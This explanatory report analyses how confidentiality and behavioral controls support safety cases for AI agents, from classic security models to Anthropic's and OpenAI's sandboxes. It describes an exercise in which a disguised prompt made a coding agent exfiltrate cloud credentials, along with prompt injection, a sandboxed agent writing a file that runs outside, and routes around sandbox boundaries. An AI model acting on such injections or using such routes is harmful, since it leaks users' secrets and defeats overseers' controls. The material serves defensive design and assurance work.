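# Confidentiality controls and behavioral controls in safety cases for AI agents

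## AI agents, safety cases and the two kinds of control

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its outputs become actions such as running code, sending requests or changing files. Organizations now use agents in coding, banking and commerce, where a misread instruction or an attacker's message can lead to a deleted database or a wrong payment. Developers therefore add safeguards that limit what the agent can learn, for example by hiding passwords from it, or what it can do, for example by blocking changes to a folder. Anyone arguing that an agent is safe enough to use has to know which kind of limit each safeguard provides, because the two kinds support different conclusions.

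### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model by itself produces only text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software that detects requests written in an agreed format ("run this command", "send this message"), carries them out, and returns the results to the model as text. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes what happened, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In the post's example, an agent processes photos of receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense through the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may detect that it lacks the cap amount and ask whether to fetch the expense policy.

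Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model works under, such as a rule never to submit an expense without confirmation. The tools are the services the model can use. In Anthropic's example, Claude can read a receipt without tools but can't file it. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach.

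Many safeguards act between a request and its execution. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes the call that an agent proposes from the call that the system executes. The two differ once developers put a gate between them, which checks each proposed action before execution and can refuse it. A gate can enforce the rule "never restore a phone line after the record shows an ended contract", but not "run a diagnostic after every repair", because refusing calls doesn't cause the diagnostic to run.

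### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers work from precise specifications. It is harder to apply to AI systems because their behavior varies with the prompt and developers discover many of their capabilities only after training.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, who also sort safety claims into types, describe the three elements of such a case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the rule that leads from the facts to the claim. For a coding agent, a very small safety case could run as follows:

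- Claim: the agent will not change any file outside the project folder.
- Argument: every command the agent issues runs under an operating-system rule that refuses writes outside that folder.
- Evidence: the configuration that sets the rule, and a log of attempted writes outside the folder, all of which failed.

Suppose the developer keeps the claim but replaces the evidence with tests showing that the agent cannot read any file outside the folder. Even if the tests are excellent, they do not support the claim, because a program can overwrite or delete a file it has never read.

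Evidence also varies in strength, even when it concerns the right property. Huang distinguishes between exact guarantees, results that hold only for a named test suite, bounds on a risk, and mere description. A gate gives an exact guarantee for the calls it refuses, if every relevant call passes through it. Logs give weaker evidence. In 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer-service agent, the benchmark's scoring marked 231 as failures. When Huang added a rule checker, a check on whether the agent's reasons still stood, and an early-warning monitor, the number of flagged runs rose to 407. Huang does not treat the remaining 49 as evidence of compliance, because they may contain failures that the checks don't cover.

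### What each kind of control limits

A confidentiality control is a safeguard that limits what a party can learn. That party is the agent unless the text names another. A behavioral control is a safeguard that limits which actions the agent takes, or which of its actions take effect. The definition includes effects because a gate lets the agent propose any action and intervenes only after the proposal.

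Reading a file is an action, so a rule against reading it blocks an action, but the rule still counts as a confidentiality control because it prevents the agent from learning the file's contents. A rule against writing to the file is a behavioral control because it prevents a change in the world, regardless of what the agent knows.

Computer security researchers made this distinction long before language models existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed unauthorized release of information separately from unauthorized modification and denial of use. They noted that an intruder can modify information without seeing it, and that one who blocks others from using a system may be unable to read anything in it.

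The common security term "access" also blurs the distinction between confidentiality and behavioral controls. The standard US definition, as given in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, covers both the ability to learn the information in a system and the ability to control the system's components and functions. The claim "the agent has no access to the payroll system" in a safety case could therefore mean that the agent cannot see salaries, that it cannot change them, or both. Evidence that supports one of these meanings may not support the other at all.

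### Confidential from whom

Every confidentiality control keeps information from a particular party. The official US definition, in the *confidentiality* entry of the national standards agency NIST, covers restrictions on both "access and disclosure", which are different restrictions for an agent. Hiding a password from the agent restricts its access, while stopping an agent that knows the password from telling an outsider restricts disclosure. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the second with a tax adviser, who needs a client's income figures but should not be able to pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They call the corresponding property of software "confinement", where a borrowed program may have the data but cannot release it.

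Agents often have information that they must keep from some of the people they talk to. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated attacks on agent applications, includes a scenario on Clawith, an enterprise platform where agents take part in group chats. An administrator has given the agent client information in a private conversation. The attacker joins the group as an ordinary member and tries to get the agent to post that information there. The test checks the agent's group messages for the disclosure. An agent that passes has withheld the information from the group but still has it, so the result does not support a claim that the agent cannot access the information.

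Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The prompt asked Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. According to Anthropic, a file boundary would have kept the credentials out of the agent's reach, and a block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfer whatever the agent had read. With only the traffic block, the outsider would have learned nothing, but the agent would still have held working credentials and could have used them at any destination the block permits. The block is a behavioral control on the agent that also serves as a confidentiality control against the outsider,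 and a safety case has to specify which role it relies on.

### Sorting the common safeguards

The table sorts six widely used safeguards by the limit they impose.

| Safeguard | How it works | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | An isolated computing environment has rules on what code inside it may read, write and contact | Both: read rules limit knowledge, write and network rules limit action |
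| Secret isolation | Passwords, keys and tokens stay outside the agent's environment, and a trusted program (a broker) uses them on its behalf | Confidentiality, against the agent |
| Allow-list | The agent may use only the destinations, tools or commands on a list | Behavioral; a list of destinations also keeps data from parties not on it |
| Information-flow labels | Software tags data by sensitivity or by trustworthiness of source, and blocks calls that break a policy on the tags | Sensitivity tags: confidentiality, against recipients. Trust tags: behavioral |
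| Monitor | A program or person reviews the agent's actions or reasoning and can flag or block them | Behavioral, to the extent that it can block |
| Refusal | The model itself decides not to carry out a request | Behavioral; a refusal to reveal something also protects it from the person asking |

Secret isolation is the purest confidentiality control in the table, and it shows that such a control may do little to restrict an agent's behavior. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can mask a credential so that the agent's commands receive only a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real value on requests to approved hosts. These requests still authenticate, so the agent can do anything the credential permits at those hosts.

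Allow-lists often leave some decisions to judgment. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex, its coding agent, permits expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An entry on an allow-list also grants more than it may appear to, because the agent can use every function the permitted domain offers. Anthropic therefore now regards each entry as a "capability grant".

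The term "information-flow label" covers two kinds of control. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that run over many queries, separates confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from flowing to unauthorized destinations, from integrity labels, which keep untrusted data from influencing actions that require more trusted inputs. An integrity label hides no data. For example, it lets the agent read a stranger's email but prevents the email from determining where a payment goes.

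Monitors and refusals both act on behavior, but neither sets a fixed boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions a "per-action control, not an isolation boundary". Anthropic writes that training and other defenses inside the model, which include refusals, shape what the agent tends to do but don't change what it can do.

### The single rule as the unit

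The first row of the table is labeled "both", and most safeguards with a product name also combine the two kinds of control. When a user turns on the Claude Code sandbox, for example, shell commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. The list of permitted network domains starts empty. By default, though, the same commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. The default sandbox is therefore a fairly tight behavioral control and a loose confidentiality control, and a reader cannot tell either from the sentence "the agent runs in a sandbox". Even a rule that blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file does not stop Claude Code's separate Read tool, which follows its own permission rules.

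OpenAI's Codex lets users set confidentiality and behavioral rules in the same profile. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the project folder writable, makes one configuration folder read-only, blocks access to files ending in ".env" (where programmers often store passwords), and allows connections to a few named domains. The settings are independent, and OpenAI notes that a user can make local secrets unreadable "without turning off workspace writes". A single line of the profile can set rules for both reading and writing, since "deny" blocks both, while "read" allows reading but blocks writing.

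The classification therefore applies to individual rules, such as permission to read one file, write to another or contact a particular host. Permissions in office software can be classified the same way. In Anthropic's products, for example, a user can let Claude always read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Two warnings in Anthropic's sandbox guide follow the same division. The first is that any sandbox that allows outgoing connections can still leak data the agent can read, and the second is that any sandbox that gives the agent a writable project folder still lets it alter the code there.

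Some designs treat limits on what an agent can observe and limits on what it can directly modify as separate properties from the start. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, uses the term "agent confinement" to cover both, which is broader than Saltzer and Schroeder's use of the word. Each agent in Sterling's architecture sees only the data its job requires and cannot change anything itself. It proposes changes to a supervising component, which checks them against fixed rules. One of Sterling's examples shows why the second restriction is needed. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and neither can see what the other is doing. If both can spend directly, they can exceed the budget together, and restricting what they see does not prevent this. The supervising component prevents it by refusing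 the second purchase.

### Two other ways of sorting

Anthropic sorts defenses by the component they apply to: the environment where the agent runs, the model, and the external content the agent can reach. This division is useful for engineers, but it groups rules on reading with rules on writing under "environment".

A paper from November 2026 comes closer to the distinction between confidentiality and behavioral controls. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes an agent by two sets. Its accessible knowledge, K₀, contains the relevant propositions it can reach without running experiments and without taking actions that expand its permissions. Informally, this is whatever the agent can read under its initial access. Its control, C, contains the actions it can execute under its current permissions, tools, physical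 access and institutional authorizations:

C = {a ∈ A : a is permitted and executable by the agent}, where A is the set of all actions.

Under these definitions, when an agent breaks into a server and reads a secret there, Luuk counts the break-in as a gain in control, which then enlarges K₀. On this account, a limit on what an agent knows holds only as long as the limits on action that protect it.

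Luuk expresses an agent's impact as the sum IKC + KC + C, with intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) each scored from 0 to 1. The sum is zero when control is zero, but when knowledge is zero C remains, so an agent with authority and no understanding can still have large effects. Luuk compares such an agent to rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state. The formula makes the idea clear but is weak evidence for it, because Luuk constructed it from axioms, one of which is that control can create impact without deep understanding. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device rather than a calibrated law.

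The paper's simulations do not fill the gap, because they contain no harmful actions that a safeguard could prevent. They measure how long an artificial agent needs to make every discovery open to it by testing hypotheses. Each scenario has 100 hypotheses that can affect the result, and most scenarios add dead ends (900 in the digital scenario). The simulations represent restrictions on control only as authorization delays on some tests. In the digital scenario, these delays cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over a regular one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

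Luuk's division also shows a drawback of classifying whole products. The paper lists sandboxing among the limits on acquiring knowledge, and least privilege (granting only the permissions a task requires) among the limits on turning know-how into action. The first category suits a sandbox with strict read rules, but it fits the Claude Code default poorly, because that sandbox leaves most of the disk readable and mainly restricts writes and connections.

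### From what an agent can learn to what it will do

Knowledge and action affect each other, so evidence about one can be mistaken for evidence about the other. An agent that has never held a password cannot post it in a group chat. But an agent that cannot read a database may still be able to delete it, and an agent with all the right facts may still act against them. In one of the telecom runs that Huang examined, the agent read that a line's contract had ended, restored the line anyway, and received a passing score. Security researchers formalize "cannot learn" as noninterference, which requires that what an observer sees stays the same when only the secret changes. This property does not cover harm. A safety case that rests on it must also establish when evidence that an agent cannot learn something supports a claim about what the agent will do.

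## Why a limit on knowledge does not by itself limit action

In the 1970s and 1980s, security researchers studied the relationship between what a program can learn and what it can do, mostly for military computers that held files at several levels of secrecy. Their models show why proving that a program cannot learn something does not establish what it will do. Simple probability shows when such a proof does rule out a harmful action.

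### Early models of secrecy and integrity

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modeled a computer as a machine that moves from state to state as programs request access to files. They wanted to certify that no security compromise could occur. They defined a compromise as unauthorized access to information, meaning access by a party that lacks the right clearance or has no need to know. The definition does not mention altering or destroying a file.

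The model that grew out of this work has two main rules. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) restates them for subjects (running programs) and objects (files and other stores of data), each of which has a security level:

- A subject may observe an object only if level(object) ≤ level(subject).
- A subject may modify an object only if level(subject) ≤ level(object).

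The observation rule stops an unclassified program from reading a secret file, and the modification rule stops a secret program from copying what it has read into an unclassified file. Together they let information move only upward, even when programs misbehave. But an unclassified program can overwrite a top-secret file it cannot read without breaking either rule, because overwriting carries no secret downward.

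Kenneth Biba, who wrote the MITRE report, wanted to close this gap. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. No single security level can express both requirements. Biba therefore gave every subject and object a second label, an integrity level, and reversed the two rules. Under his "strict integrity" policy, a subject may modify only objects at or below its own integrity level and may observe only objects at or above it. The policy limits observation because a trusted program that runs a corrupted subroutine can make harmful changes itself. Biba also barred subjects from calling on other subjects of higher integrity.

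He also described looser versions. The ring policy lets a program read anything but relies on the program to check what it reads. The low-water mark policy lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least trusted object it has read. A program can therefore lose the right to modify files it needs, and only restarting it restores that right.

These rules limit action directly, but they don't guarantee good behavior. The MITRE report defines integrity as adherence to a code of behavior, whatever the merits of that code, and assumes that someone has verified the program at the start. The rules protect the verified program from corruption by others, while Biba relied on program verification to address faults inside it. Developers have no comparable way to verify a language model. Integrity levels can therefore restrict which files an agent changes and whose data influences it, but they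 can't establish that the agent will make good changes to the files it is allowed to modify.

In discussing how to assign levels to people, Biba argued in the same report that someone trusted not to divulge information is also unlikely to modify it maliciously, because people who are trustworthy in one respect tend to be trustworthy in the other. This argument has some force when an investigator has examined the person's character. It does not apply to a program that merely lacks a file, because keeping the file from the program reveals nothing about how the program tends to behave.

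Blocking reads is enough to stop a program from leaking a file. But protecting the file's integrity requires some trust in the programs that may write to it, as Purdue University's lecture slides *Access Control* point out.

Businesses had the same concern for different reasons. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper that led to a workshop later that year. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier research had favored confidentiality, which the defense establishment needed, at the expense of integrity, which commerce needed. They proposed a policy of well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. In a bookkeeping department, for example, a clerk could change balances only through a program that posts matching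 debits and credits, the person who orders goods could not approve the payment, and a log would record who did what. These controls would prevent the clerk from falsifying the ledger alone, even if the clerk could read all of it.

### Noninterference

The Bell–LaPadula rules cover reads and writes of labeled objects, but information can also escape indirectly, for instance through an error message that appears only when a secret file exists. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, therefore defined secrecy by its result. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To check this, take any sequence of commands w and strike out every command that came from the first group, G. For every user u in the second group, the two sequences must give the same output:

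output(w, u) = output(w without G's commands, u)

The property became a standard basis for military policies on multilevel secrecy, according to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked.

When a developer wants to keep a secret from an AI agent, noninterference requires that the secret not affect anything the agent observes. If this property holds, the agent's actions do not vary with the secret either, given the same random choices. But the property does not restrict which actions the agent takes, so an agent that deletes a database in every run can still satisfy it.

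Goguen and Meseguer also excluded two ways of learning a secret: inferring it from information that a user is allowed to have, and receiving information from outside the system. An agent with no path to the payroll records could still estimate a salary from a published job advertisement.

### Claims about one run and claims about several

The two kinds of claim also need different tests. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Such a mechanism sees the current run up to the present moment. It sees neither the future nor what the program would have done in other circumstances. A policy that it can enforce must therefore meet three requirements:

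- The policy judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- Once the beginning of a run violates the policy, nothing that happens later can repair the violation.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this form "safety properties", a narrower use of "safety" than in "safety case". "The agent never deletes the database" is a safety property because a single run containing a deletion violates it, and a gate can block the command. Access control policies are also safety properties. But Schneider showed only that a policy must be a safety property for this kind of enforcement to work, and some safety properties can't be enforced by any mechanism.

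Whether an agent learns nothing about a secret cannot be checked by judging each run by itself. Suppose a secret digit is 7, and a log shows that the agent printed 7. The output reveals nothing if the agent always prints 7, but it reveals the digit if the agent prints whatever the digit is. The log looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a run with a different digit.

Developers who want to stop leaks with a monitor enforce a rule stricter than "no information leaks". Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it stops the program if a message follows a read. This keeps the file's contents out of messages, but it also blocks every harmless message after a read. In a safety case, a log showing that the rule held is direct evidence that the program sent no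 messages after reading a file. To claim that nothing leaked, developers also need to argue that the contents could only have left through messages.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general form for claims about several runs of a system. A trace is the record of one run, and a system is modeled as the set T of all its possible traces. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if every one of its traces is in P (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, and a system satisfies it if its whole set of traces is a member of H (T ∈ H). Noninterference is a hyperproperty because it permits a trace only if the system also contains a matching trace without the secret inputs. Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They did not prove this for all information-flow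 policies because researchers have no agreed definition of one.

For some of these policies, two runs are enough to prove a violation. "Observational determinism" requires that runs which start out the same to a public observer go on looking the same, so a pair that diverges violates it. Other policies take more runs. If a system splits a secret into k shares and can reveal one per run, an observer needs k runs to collect them all. Clarkson and Schneider proved that whenever k runs suffice to show a violation, an analyst can check the policy as an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) turned the idea into HyperLTL, a formal language whose formulas refer to several runs at once, and presented a prototype checker for part of it. The equivalent test for an agent is to run it twice, changing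 only the secret, and compare all its inputs and actions.

The number of runs is a useful guide to the evidence a claim needs, but it doesn't exactly match the division between confidentiality and behavior. A single log can refute the confidentiality rule "The agent never opens the salary file." No single run can settle a behavioral claim such as "The agent deletes data in fewer than one run in 10,000." Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, a limit on a service's average response time over all its runs.

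Confidentiality claims can also fail when a developer adds restrictions. By contrast, a new block on the agent's actions can't break a trace property such as "never deletes the database", because it only rules out runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the bit is, so it meets a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If someone removes all the runs except those that output the bit, the system reveals it every time. Similarly, if a gate refuses an agent's payments to firms under secret investigation, the agent can learn from each refusal that the firm is under investigation. Some confidentiality properties, such as observational determinism, do survive added restrictions, but a developer has to check whether a given property does.

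### Two agents that separate the claims

For example, a housekeeping agent on a company server might have no passwords and be blocked by the operating system from reading the customer database, but still have permission to write to the folder that contains it. The agent could then delete the database to free disk space. If a tester replaced every customer record and repeated the run, the agent would see the same things and issue the same command. (This assumes that the system replies "done" and not "412,000 records deleted", which would reveal a little.) The agent would therefore destroy customer data without learning anything about the customers. A team that only tested whether it could extract records through the agent would not detect this failure.

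A payroll agent without permission to change anything might read every salary in the company, add them up, and report whether the total matches the ledger. The claim that it cannot learn salaries is false, yet it does nothing forbidden. Confidentiality claims and behavioral claims do not imply each other, so a safety case needs additional premises to derive one from the other.

### When secrecy does prevent an action

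Some actions require a secret. For example, a bank might accept a transfer only from a caller who presents the right token, a long random string. An agent without the token can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly has an upper limit.

The relevant measure is min-entropy, which depends on the single most likely value of the secret. If that value has probability p, the min-entropy is h = −log₂ p bits, so an attacker's best first guess succeeds with probability 2^(−h). An attacker with n guesses can test n different values, none more likely than 2^(−h), and succeeds with probability at most n·2^(−h). Now suppose k bits leak, meaning that the attacker sees one of at most 2^k possible clues and can prepare a different list of n guesses for each. The lists together contain at most n·2^k values, which gives the bound:

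chance of success ≤ n·2^(k−h)

| Secret | h | Bits leaked (k) | Guesses (n) | Upper limit on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 128-bit token | 128 | 0 | 1 billion | about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Random 128-bit token | 128 | 40 | 1 billion | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random 128-bit token | 128 | 98 | 1 billion | about 0.93 |
| Random six-digit code | 19.9 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Random six-digit code, last digit leaked | 19.9 | 3.3 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

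Secrecy alone is enough for the token. At a billion guesses per second, an agent would need around ten quadrillion years to reach a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, and even a leak of 40 bits makes no practical difference.

The six-digit code is different, because the 0.001 figure holds only if a behavioral control, such as an account lockout, stops the agent after 1,000 attempts. Without that control, the agent can try all million codes and is certain to succeed. A limit on each account may not be enough, because an agent that makes 1,000 guesses against each of 1,000 accounts has about a 63% chance of opening at least one. The bound also assumes a random code. If one customer in 50 picks 123456, the min-entropy falls to 5.6 bits and a first guess of 123456 works 2% of the time.

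### Four conditions for the inference

The guessing bound limits the chance that the agent produces the token. A safety case usually needs a broader claim, for example that the agent will not move money out of the company's account. Evidence that the agent lacks the token supports that claim if four conditions hold:

1. The harm needs the information. The bank must reject every transfer request that comes without the token, which a developer establishes by testing the bank's interface and not the agent.
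2. The agent cannot guess the information, derive it or find it elsewhere. The bound covers guessing, but the token may also sit in an old log file or a colleague's message, or follow a pattern that the agent can work out from expired tokens.
3. No other component will use the information on the agent's behalf. A broker that adds the token to the agent's requests breaks this condition, as does a confused deputy, a program that the agent can lead into misusing its own authority. Biba's rule against calling on subjects of higher integrity addresses the same danger.
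4. No other route leads to the same harm. An agent that can edit invoices could change a supplier's account number and wait for the finance department to pay.

Tests of what the agent knows are relevant only to whether it can guess, derive or find the token. The remaining conditions concern the bank, the other software and the company's procedures, so evaluating the agent alone cannot show that they hold.

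This also affects the number that a safety case can quote. The money can leave only if the agent guesses the token or one of the other assumptions fails. If q is the probability that at least one of them fails, then

chance of harm ≤ n·2^(k−h) + q

Suppose the developer believes there is a 1% chance that an overlooked route exists. The upper bound on the probability of harm is then about 1%, and quoting only the 3 × 10⁻³⁰ chance of guessing the token would understate it by a factor of more than 10²⁷. Searching for other routes might lower this bound, but lengthening the token would not.

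### When hiding information increases harm

Besides failing to help, hiding information can make things worse, and a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s explains when. Blackwell compared sources of information about an uncertain state of the world. One source is at least as informative as another if someone could reproduce the second source's signals by adding random noise to the first's, without looking at the true state. He proved that this holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever its goals and prior beliefs, can expect to do at least as well with the first source as with the second.

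Hiding a fact from an agent replaces an informative signal with noise. By Blackwell's theorem, this can never benefit an agent that uses information well, judged by its own goals, as long as its available actions stay the same and nobody else reacts to what it knows. The effect on other people depends on how the agent's goals relate to theirs. Hiding information from an agent that wants to cause harm cannot increase the harm it expects to cause, but an agent that wants to avoid harm may lose information it needs to do so.

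Both effects appear when a hostile agent wants to attack a company's real server and the company also runs a decoy. With one attempt, the agent succeeds with probability 1 if it knows which host is real, but only 0.5 if it considers both equally likely. The second case is the guessing bound with h = 1 and n = 1. A second attempt raises the probability to 1 even without that knowledge.

Suppose a well-meaning agent has the job of attacking simulated targets in security exercises, and attacks only what it thinks is simulated. Its next target is equally likely to be real or simulated. If the agent knows which, it attacks only the simulated target and does no harm. If the developer removes that information and the agent assumes the target is part of an exercise, it attacks in both cases, and the probability of harm rises from 0 to 0.5. Agents have made this kind of mistake with real systems.

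This can happen even if the agent is not careless. Suppose it values a finished exercise at 2 and an attack on a real system at −1. With full information, it attacks only in the exercise and expects 0.5 × 2 = 1. Without that information, it attacks anyway, because attacking gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and holding back gives 0. Its expected value has fallen from 1 to 0.5, as Blackwell's theorem allows, and there is now an even chance that it attacks a real system. If it instead valued an attack on a real system at −3, it would hold back, doing no harm but never finishing an exercise. The evidence that the agent cannot tell real targets from simulated ones is the same in both cases. The amount of harm depends on how the agent behaves when it is unsure.

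### Whether the distinction collapses

One objection to separating the two kinds of control is that every action is also a flow of information. When an agent deletes a file, anyone who later looks for the file sees something different, so information has passed from the agent to that person. The older papers support this objection. Under the MITRE report's definition, a subject modifies information if a later observation of that information comes out differently. Goguen and Meseguer apply noninterference to the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file. If those commands do not interfere with a user, they cannot change what the user reads from the file. Goguen and Meseguer also use noninterference to state that only a designated security officer can change anyone's permissions, which is a limit on action.

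As the objection says, one formalism can express both kinds of limit, but they restrict influence in opposite directions. "The customer records do not interfere with the agent" means that the agent learns nothing about the records, while "the agent does not interfere with readers of the customer records" means that the agent cannot alter what those readers see. Proving one does not prove the other. Goguen and Meseguer call users who can observe others without affecting them "invisible". The payroll agent is nearly invisible, since it sees every salary and affects only its own report. The housekeeping agent is the reverse case, because it affects the database without seeing its contents. A safety case that cites noninterference therefore has to specify who must not affect whom, and the property can support a behavioral claim when the agent is the party that must have no effect.

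However, full noninterference is often too strict a behavioral requirement. A payments agent has to affect the company's accounts, so the requirement should be that it pays the right invoices. Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions suit that kind of rule better, since they let a user change data only in approved ways.

Another version of the objection concerns passwords. Someone who learns a working password can log in, so knowing it seems to be a power to act, and hiding it seems to limit action. Goguen and Meseguer distinguish an abstract capability, which is a permission recorded in the system, from a concrete one, such as a very long string that the system uses to implement the permission. A password is a concrete capability, and an agent can have either the password or the permission without the other. If an administrator cancels the password, the agent still knows it but can no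 longer log in. If a broker logs in for the agent, the agent can act without ever knowing the password. The agent's power depends on whether the system accepts the password or the broker's requests, so evidence about that power has to come from the system as well as from the agent.

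## Sandboxes

For many agents, a sandbox is the first part of the system that decides whether an action takes effect. Different rules in the sandbox cover files, programs, network connections and stored data.

### The rules one by one

| Rule on | What it limits | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| File reads | Knowledge | Changes to files the agent cannot see |
| File writes | Action | Harm from files that other programs later use |
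| Processes (running programs) | Both: which programs the agent can control, and which it can observe | Tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Network in | Knowledge, and the influence of outside text on the agent | Misleading text from permitted sources |
| Network out | Action, and what outsiders can learn | Everything that permitted destinations accept |
| Persistence after the session | Both: what a later session can learn, and how long a change lasts | Data stored somewhere the cleanup does not reach |

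A sandbox limits what an agent can read most tightly when it starts with no files visible. Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains its products describes Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs code in a simulated computer. That computer shows only a workspace folder picked by the user and one settings folder. A link inside a permitted folder can still point to a file elsewhere, so the software has to follow each link before it checks whether the path is allowed.

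Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode keeps an agent from deleting a contract, but the agent can still replace the contract's text. Write rules also limit only where the agent writes a file, and the file may have its effect somewhere else. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) discusses research by Pillar Security in which an agent never left its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran, so a log of the agent's own actions would contain no violation.

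Rules on processes have to cover whatever the agent starts, or a command could escape its limits by launching a second program. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the Claude Code sandbox therefore covers every script and subprocess that a command spawns. Hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to other services) fall outside the sandbox, as does the separate Read tool. Anthropic notes that covering hooks and MCP servers requires a wider boundary around all of Claude Code. On Linux, users who want to block Unix domain sockets (channels between programs on the same computer) must also install Anthropic's optional filter. A program at the other end of such a channel may have permissions that the agent lacks, and may use them on the agent's behalf.

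It is hard to write network rules that let data in without letting any out. An agent that downloads a page first sends a request, and the address in the request can carry data out. A connection that developers allow for research therefore also lets the agent disclose some information and take some actions. Incoming pages can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that steers the agent's behavior toward an attacker's goals. Anthropic runs a proxy outside the sandbox to check the destinations Claude Code connects to.

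On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, a session's file system disappears when the session ends, so later sessions cannot read what was stored there and harmful changes to it do not last. Coding and office agents need files that persist, and many also keep memories and standing instructions. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in any of these takes effect again each time the agent starts.

Some research sandboxes can reverse an agent's changes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, including one that describes a design for grouping actions into reversible units and another that describes a design for restoring an earlier state within milliseconds. Reversal can repair an overwritten file but cannot recall data that has already left the computer, so a safety case can rely on it for some failures of write rules but not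 for leaks.

### Containers, operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines

Developers can enforce these rules with several technologies. A container gives programs their own files and network settings, but it usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs on the machine. An operating-system sandbox attaches restrictions to ordinary programs on the user's computer. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. Anthropic uses a different one for each of its main products:

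| | Container (claude.ai) | Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A simulated computer on the user's machine |
| What the agent can damage | Temporary files of the session | The workspace | The workspace |
| Main drawback | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's files | Users must be able to judge requests for exceptions | Slower start, and security software cannot see inside |

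Claude Code originally asked for approval before every write, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and they paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, where the agent works largely without interruption, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

That figure measures convenience, since a developer who once saw 100 permission requests now sees 16. Users would have refused roughly seven of the original 100, but Anthropic does not report how many of those seven were among the 84 that disappeared. The sandbox now blocks or still requires approval for any of those actions that reach outside the workspace, while the agent performs any that stay inside it without asking.

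The workspace may also be the most valuable thing on the computer. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the Cowork workspace, and it designed the virtual machine so that the agent can reach nothing else until the user connects other services. Even an uncompromised agent can cause trouble there, because the sandbox doesn't stop it from rewriting files nobody asked it to touch while tidying a folder. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and found no access control paper in the survey that addressed the problem.

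The strength of the boundary also depends on what can make exceptions to it. In Claude Code, a privileged program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command unprotected. Cowork's first version had no such program, because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the part that runs the model out of the virtual machine, because the product had been unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, but code still runs inside it.

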